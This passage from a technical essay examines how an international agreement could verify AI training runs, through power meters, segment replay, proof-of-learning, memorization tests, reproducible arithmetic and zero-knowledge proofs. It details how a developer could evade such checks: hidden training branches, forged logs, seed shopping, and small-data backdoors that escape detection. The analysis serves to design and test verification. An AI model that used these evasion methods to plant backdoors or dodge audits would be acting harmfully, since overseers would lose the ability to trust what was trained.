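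If the inspectors happened to find a snapshot from a hidden branch, it would be strong evidence, because its weights would match no registered run. But Shavit's guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the threshold, since a snapshot from before the threshold does not incriminate anyone. A branch that the verifier counts from its own beginning would never reach twice the threshold.

Most proposed thresholds have the same gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set numerical thresholds. Two of those four would license or monitor training from 10²⁵ operations, and seven of these branches together would stay below that. Only one proposal sets a limit for post-training, banning it above 10²³ operations. That limit would cover the branch, but the proposal also bans any training above 10²⁴, so the model could not have been trained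 under it.

Accounting rules can widen the gap. Casper and colleagues reject earlier guidance that excluded repeated computation and discarded branches, because developers could use it to hide much of their work. But to avoid discouraging safety work, they would exempt activities that only reduce risks to society, such as fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests. In an agreement about safety training, the exemption would cover the branches that the verifier needs to count.

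#### Power meters and hidden sites

A meter on the power supply does not depend on the developer's own records. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computation such a meter cannot rule out. For one type of chip, the worst case was 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster number format. With the most favourable restrictions on the developer, including re-execution of the declared work, it fell to 5.9%. If the chips could complete one pretraining run in the monitored period, 5.9% of their capacity would still be enough for five hidden branches.

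Meters are better at distinguishing training from other work. In simulations for *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs on a cluster whose operator claimed only to be answering users' requests. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day they caught at least 87% of such runs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a sensor on a GPU's power supply that detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between declared requests, but it could miss hidden training if the operator had also trained during the recording that the monitor used for comparison. A branch run alongside declared training would probably be harder to detect than one run among users' requests, because the branch and the declared work would both be training.

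The developer could also take the checkpoint to another site. Completing the branch in the example within a month would take about 490 chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that sites with hundreds or a few thousand chips may be hard to exempt from monitoring, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects that violators might have small secret sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that inspections, suppliers' records and satellite images can help find such sites, but that a well-hidden one would still be hard to detect.

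Copying a checkpoint out of a data centre to train a branch elsewhere might leave a trace. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all traffic in and out of the data centre, which the developer would later have to match to its declared work. The weights of the largest K2-Horizon model take up 758 gigabytes, so a copy would be conspicuous on a connection with little other traffic. But the K2 Team routinely backed up its checkpoints to Amazon's cloud, and a developer could do the same and train the branch from the backup.

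Hidden branches are much less useful when the beacon issues the seed, because the developer cannot release a branch whose seed does not match the register. The developer can still wait for the seed, train the branch in secret, see how it turns out, and then decide whether to fake a failure of the official one. If the agreement permits no redraws, knowing the result in advance helps only if training again with the same seed can produce a different model.

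## Checking that the declared seed and order were used

A rule for drawing the seed restrains a developer only if the developer trains with that seed. Suppose the beacon assigns seed s to the safety filter, but the developer prefers a filter it trained with a different seed. The developer releases that filter and hands over a record that lists s as its seed.

The verifier can check part of this record exactly and with little computation. It computes s from the commitment and the beacon value, runs the agreed generator, and compares the resulting initial weights and data order with the declared ones. It is much harder to check whether the developer trained on those batches in that order, and whether this training produced the released weights. The direct way to check is replay, which means repeating all or part of the training.

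### Replaying a sample of segments

The checkpoints divide a run into segments. To replay a segment, the verifier loads the checkpoint at its start, trains on the declared batches with the declared seed, and compares the result with the checkpoint at its end. It can check any segment without repeating the earlier ones.

Replaying everything is rarely an option. Choi and colleagues calculate that a government doing so would need as much compute for audits as all AI developers together use for training. But it can replay a random sample. If a record has N segments, the developer has altered k of them, and the verifier replays m, the chance of hitting at least one altered segment is

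P = 1 − C(N − k, m) / C(N, m) ≈ 1 − (1 − k/N)ᵐ

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The approximation is good when m is small compared with N. For a record with 1,000 segments, the exact formula gives these chances:

| Altered segments | 10 replayed (1% of the run) | 100 replayed (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 65% |
| 100 | 65% | over 99.99% |

The developer must publish fingerprints of all its checkpoints before it learns which segments the verifier will replay. Otherwise it could make only those segments genuine.

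Random sampling is good at catching deviations that run through much of the training but poor at catching short ones. A composed data order may last only one epoch, and its last batches can matter most, as in Ganesh and colleagues' census experiments. The verifier should therefore always replay the end of the run as well as a random sample.

For an agreement about safety training, the verifier could replay that whole stage and still check pretraining by random sample. Replaying the safety training of Chang, Kuo and colleagues' chatbots would add about 4% to the compute used for training.

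### Proof-of-learning and forged records

Replay as a check on training comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which dealt with disputes over who trained a model and with companies that train models for clients. The trainer keeps a log of the checkpoints, the data points used to reach each one, signatures of those data points, and other information such as the settings and the network design. As *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) states the condition, a log is valid if every step satisfies

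d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

where θᵢ stands for the weights at checkpoint i, xᵢ for the data declared for the next step, g for the agreed update and d for a measure of distance. The tolerance ε is necessary because an honest replay rarely gives exactly the same weights.

Researchers soon found ways to make false logs that passed verification. Choi and colleagues describe several such attacks by Zhang and colleagues and by Thudi and colleagues. Generally, the forger already has the final weights and works out a training history that seems to lead to them. They can pick supposedly random initial weights close to the final ones or design data whose gradients point towards them, and the tolerance covers any remaining gap. The researchers who had proposed proof-of-learning, joined by Congyu Fang, then criticized their own scheme in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022).

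The difficulty of forging depends on what the forger may choose. If the seed determines the initial weights and the order, and the developer cannot choose the seed, most of these attacks can no longer begin. Choi and colleagues say their version of such a rule, together with their other tests, stops all published attacks that work at scale. They add that their methods are not provably robust, and they expect others to find new attacks.

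An agreement between states must also withstand more determined forgers. Proof-of-learning only had to withstand forgers who use less compute than honest training, because someone who steals a model to save money gains nothing by spending more. A developer that wants one particular model may be willing to pay several times the cost of an honest run.

Such a developer could try to join two runs by training with the assigned seed for a while, then switching to checkpoints from the run it prefers and continuing with the assigned data order. Only the segment at the join is false, so replaying ten of 1,000 segments at random would find it 1% of the time. But the weights change far more at the join than in an ordinary segment. When Choi and colleagues joined two GPT-2 runs after the ninth of 18 checkpoints, the jump was obvious, so a verifier would know which segment to replay.

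The developer could hide the jump by inserting made-up checkpoints that move from one run to the other in small steps. Choi and colleagues found that a developer could place these checkpoints so that their loss on other data looked normal. The checkpoints still failed a separate test for traces of the training data in the weights.

### Matching data to checkpoints by memorization

A model briefly remembers the examples it has just trained on. Choi and colleagues measure this for an example d and weights W as

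M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out examples) − (loss on d)

Held-out examples are ones the developer kept out of training. If the model has memorized d, its loss on d is unusually low and M is high. In the GPT-2 run, average memorization of a segment's data was highest at the checkpoint right after it, then gradually faded. The same pattern appeared in a run with two epochs and in the Pythia language models, more clearly in the larger ones.

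The verifier can use M to check whether examples were used in the segment declared for them. It takes a small sample of the examples declared for a segment and computes how much M rose for each one between the checkpoints before and after that segment. If the developer had used a different random order, about half of the sample would show a rise above the median for the whole dataset. If 65 out of 100 do, the declared order fits much better, since chance alone would produce a result that high less than once in 500 cases.

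The test needs no training. For every segment, the verifier takes 1% of the examples and computes their loss at two checkpoints. It also computes the loss of equally many held-out examples and as many from the rest of the training data. Computing a loss takes about a third as much compute as a training step, so the total is 4 × 1% / 3, or 1.3% of the compute used for training. This excludes replay, which would add 5.6% for each of the GPT-2 run's 18 segments replayed.

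#### What the test misses

Choi and colleagues note that the test can only show whether an example was in its assigned segment, not where in the segment it came. A developer could therefore choose the order within each segment. Suppose the verifier has two checkpoints per epoch of the filter run, the minimum for the test. The second half of an honest shuffle contains about 50 of the 100 harmless questions about power stations. The developer could move all 50 into the last ten batches without moving any example to another segment, and only a replay could reveal the change.

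The test also cannot find undeclared data, because the verifier does not know which examples to try. Choi and colleagues added data to one segment, either 50% more of the same kind of text or 5% of computer code. The memorization test showed nothing unusual, but the weights changed more than in neighbouring segments, and a replay exposed both additions. Smaller additions in a few segments would escape detection. The protocol therefore cannot detect backdoors that need only a little data, or that someone plants by making small changes directly to the weights.

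Memorization was also weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. This is a problem because the most recent batches can have the most influence on the finished model. A developer might also temporarily lower the learning rate without declaring it, to make suspicious weight changes look smaller. Choi and colleagues leave open whether this would work without harming the model.

### Rounding as another draw

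Hardware nondeterminism creates another loophole, because pretraining again with the same seed can produce a noticeably different model. A developer could secretly repeat the run and keep the version it prefers. Every segment of that version would pass replay, because the developer did train it as declared.

The tolerance gives the developer a second advantage. Choi and colleagues measure the error of a replay as

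‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

where Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the declared checkpoints and Ŵᵢ is the verifier's result. The error is the distance between the two results as a share of how far the weights moved during the segment. If the agreement tolerates 1%, the developer can push the weights by almost 1% of that movement in a direction of its choice. Over 1,000 segments, such pushes could add up to about ten times the movement of a typical segment, provided that later training does not undo them.

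Shorter segments allow a tighter tolerance, because rounding differences start out tiny and grow with each update. The effect of deliberately swapping two examples would probably grow in much the same way. After one update, the verifier could easily tell a swap from rounding, but after several hundred it might not be able to. However, shorter segments require more frequent checkpoints, which take much more storage, and a tighter tolerance doesn't help detect the secret repetitions, because every segment in them is computed as declared.

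### Making the arithmetic reproducible

Rounding depends on the order of additions. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, give an example with the numbers 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. Added in that order and rounded to 16 bits, they come to about 23.391. Swapping the last two numbers gives 23.375.

#### Deterministic software

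One remedy is to use deterministic kernels, which are GPU operations that always add numbers in the same order. These can make repeated runs identical on one type of chip, but Srivastava and colleagues report that they reduce efficiency significantly. Results can still differ between types of chip, because each type divides the work differently. Three types of GPU produced different models even with the same seed, the same software version and all the deterministic options switched on.

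The agreement would therefore have to name the chip as well as the software. This could be a problem for a verifier in another country that cannot buy the same chips. Choi and colleagues suggest that the verifier could instead ask the developer to retrain a chosen segment on its own cluster and save more checkpoints. The verifier would then choose a shorter segment between two of those checkpoints, and repeat the process until the segment is short enough to replay without the developer.

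#### Recorded rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues developed a method for verifiers whose chips differ from the developer's. Both parties calculate at higher precision than the model needs, for example 64 bits for a 32-bit model, and round after each intermediate calculation. This usually removes the small differences between the chips' results. It fails when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, so that one chip rounds up and the other rounds down. The developer therefore records which way it rounded in these cases, and the verifier rounds the same way.

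With this method, three types of Nvidia GPU produced exactly the same weights when training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and GPT-2, which has 117 million. The extra precision slows down training on most chips, and the developer has to store the rounding decisions. But the parties can compare short fingerprints instead of full sets of weights. The original proof-of-learning method would need over 140 times as much storage to get a low error rate by comparing weights at every step.

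Exact agreement also makes disputes easier to settle. Each party arranges the fingerprints of its checkpoints in a hash tree, in which each fingerprint covers the two below it. If the top fingerprints differ, the parties work down the trees to the first checkpoint on which they disagree. For a run of 18,000 updates with a checkpoint after each, this takes 15 comparisons. A neutral country would then need to repeat only one update to decide who is right. A developer that refuses to show a fingerprint fails the audit.

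However, more than one model can pass the check for the same seed, because the verifier copies the developer's rounding decisions. A developer with three types of chip could train once on each with the same seed and get three different models, each with a log that lets the verifier reproduce it exactly. It could perhaps also choose the direction of some borderline roundings. To prevent this, the agreement could name one chip and one set of deterministic kernels, so that each seed leads to a single model. Verifiers with other hardware could still use the log, and occasional replays on the named chip would show whether the developer had tampered with the log.

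### Do newer schemes bind the seed and the order?

Three recent proposals go beyond occasional replay of long segments. *Training Witnesses* describes a program that records every update and repeats a random few. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) replaces replay with cryptographic proofs. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025), several cloud providers repeat parts of a run. The proposals differ in whether they would stop a developer from using its own seed or data order.

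| Scheme | Does it fix the order? | Does it fix the seed? |
|---|---|---|
| *Training Witnesses* | Yes, it records every batch in sequence | It records seeds but does not check how anyone chose them |
| Akgül and colleagues, public sampling | Yes, the verifier can recompute every batch | Yes, if the agreement supplies the seed |
| Akgül and colleagues, private sampling | No, it shows only that the examples come from the agreed data and respect quotas | No, the seed stays hidden |
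| Jia and colleagues | No, though a very unusual order may stand out | No |

#### A record of every update

In *Training Witnesses*, a recording program runs alongside the training program on the developer's machines. For each update, it stores fingerprints of the batch, the weights before and after, and the optimizer's state, which includes running averages of past gradients. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so the developer cannot rearrange the entries later. A random draw then determines whether the program repeats the update and compares the results. The developer cannot predict the draw before the entry is complete.

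To check the order, the verifier computes the batches that the assigned seed requires and compares them with the recorded fingerprints. Seeds for dropout and similar choices are part of the recorded state or data, so a repeated update uses them too. The scheme does not verify the starting state of training, which is left to the verifier, who has a copy. The verifier would therefore still need a drawn seed to compare with the recorded one. The scheme permits only one attempt per registered run and rejects any run that the developer abandons.

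For a model with 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The program repeated 1% of the updates. If the developer secretly trains on different batches in k updates, the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. This chance is 95% if the developer alters all 300 updates of the filter run, but only 9.6% if it alters just the last ten. The run is short enough that the parties could repeat far more of it. If they repeated 30% of the updates, the chance of catching ten altered updates would be 97%.

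The guarantee is weaker for direct changes to the weights. The fingerprint covers only a compressed version of them, and when an update is repeated, only one randomly chosen weight is compared in full. If a developer changed 2,000 of two billion weights without changing the fingerprint, that comparison would have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding the change. This may be hard to exploit in practice. The researchers tried to alter a model with 100 million weights without changing its fingerprint, and the fingerprint revealed every attempt they report.

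A bigger concern is that the fast version of the recording program relies on disguised code, which the researchers assume the developer cannot copy, alter or imitate. They built the system to make published research more trustworthy, and this assumption is much more doubtful when a state's intelligence service supports the developer. A standard cryptographic proof that the recording program ran correctly could replace the disguise, but it would be slower.

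#### Proofs instead of replay

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. *zkDL* (2023) claimed to be the first such proof for deep learning training. These proofs take a lot of computation because the developer has to translate every multiplication and rounding step into a form the proof system can handle. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that needed 22 minutes for one update of an image classifier on 16 pictures.

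Akgül and colleagues reduce the work by using LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The developer commits to the data, the starting weights and the training program, then proves each update and combines the proofs into a single certificate. With public sampling, a shared seed and the step number determine each batch, so the verifier can recompute the whole order. If the seed comes from a beacon, this check would catch both a substituted seed and a composed order.

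Private sampling hides which examples the developer used at each step. The proof shows that the examples belong to the agreed dataset and that, for example, each epoch stays within a limit on medical texts. A developer could satisfy these conditions and still choose which examples come last. Akgül and colleagues also point out that private sampling prevents outsiders from replaying the run. A proof could in principle show that the hidden batches follow from the beacon value, which would fix the order without revealing it.

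Proving one update took 17 to 31 seconds, and checking the final certificate took less than 0.2 seconds. The larger dataset has 200,000 examples, so one epoch at the stated batch size of 64 has 3,125 updates, which would take 15 to 27 hours to prove one after another. These are the developers' own figures and need independent confirmation, because even a small adapter requires a calculation through the whole model at each update.

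The proofs also allow a tolerance. They use fixed-point numbers and approximate some functions, and any new weight within a stated margin of the exact result passes. The method does not cover safety training that changes all of a large model's weights, or the pretraining before it.

Other proofs would not help check the seed or data order. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes one that certifies how well a finished checkpoint performs on inputs chosen by an auditor. The computation it requires does not depend on the length of training. A developer could obtain this certificate for any sufficiently good model, whichever seed the developer had used.

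#### Repeating parts of a run elsewhere

Jia and colleagues designed a method to protect clients who cannot train a model themselves. The client divides the run into short parts. One provider does all of them, and other providers repeat a few chosen at random. The client then measures how differently the resulting models behave. Honest results should be similar, while a provider that plants a backdoor should produce an outlier. In tests on image classifiers where half of the providers cheated, the method identified 99.6% of the cheats.

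If a run has T updates and n providers each compute the same m parts of k updates, the chance of covering one particular altered update is mk/T. This adds mk(n − 1) updates. For example, one training job had 45 parts of 2,000 updates. Using three providers for nine of these parts would give a 20% chance of covering the altered update and increase the total number of updates computed by 40%.

The providers in these tests used different random seeds, so the method treats differences due to the seed as normal. It would not detect that a developer had chosen the best of 100 seeds. The researchers expect that a backdoor made by reordering clean data would still be distinguishable from randomly ordered training, but a mild rearrangement might not be. An agreement could adapt the method by giving every provider the same seed and repeating single updates. Results from honest providers would then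 differ only because of hardware and software, so a wrong batch would be much easier to notice.

### What a foreign verifier would have to see

A developer may be willing to prove that it followed the recipe but not to hand its model to a rival state. Under Choi and colleagues' protocol, the verifier receives the training data, code and checkpoints, and the developer has to trust the verifier to keep them secret. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. The developer would send the verifier only fingerprints, and the data and weights would never leave the cluster.

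*Training Witnesses* can keep the training method and undeclared data private, although the record shows that undeclared data exist. The verifier still needs the complete starting state and the final weights. The starting state reveals little when a run begins from random weights, but in safety training it is the pretrained model, which is probably what the developer most wants to protect.

The proofs by Akgül and colleagues reveal the least. The verifier sees the settings, fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after training, and whether the developer kept to its quotas. Public sampling also reveals the seed and the position of each example's fingerprint in the order, but not the example's content. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), zero-knowledge proofs of training do not hide the training procedure, because the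 method of checking contains it. Revealing the procedure matters less when both parties have already agreed on the recipe.

Replicated training reveals much more, since every provider receives the data and current weights for the parts it repeats. The method also requires that the providers don't collude. Two rival states could use providers in neutral countries, but each state would have to believe that the other had no influence over those providers.

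*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that an AI system could inspect the sensitive material and report only a result that is safe to share. In 2025 it estimated that this would take one to four years, and warned that the system would have to resist jailbreaks. Both states would also have to trust the inspecting model, so they would need to know how it was trained and how its seed was chosen.
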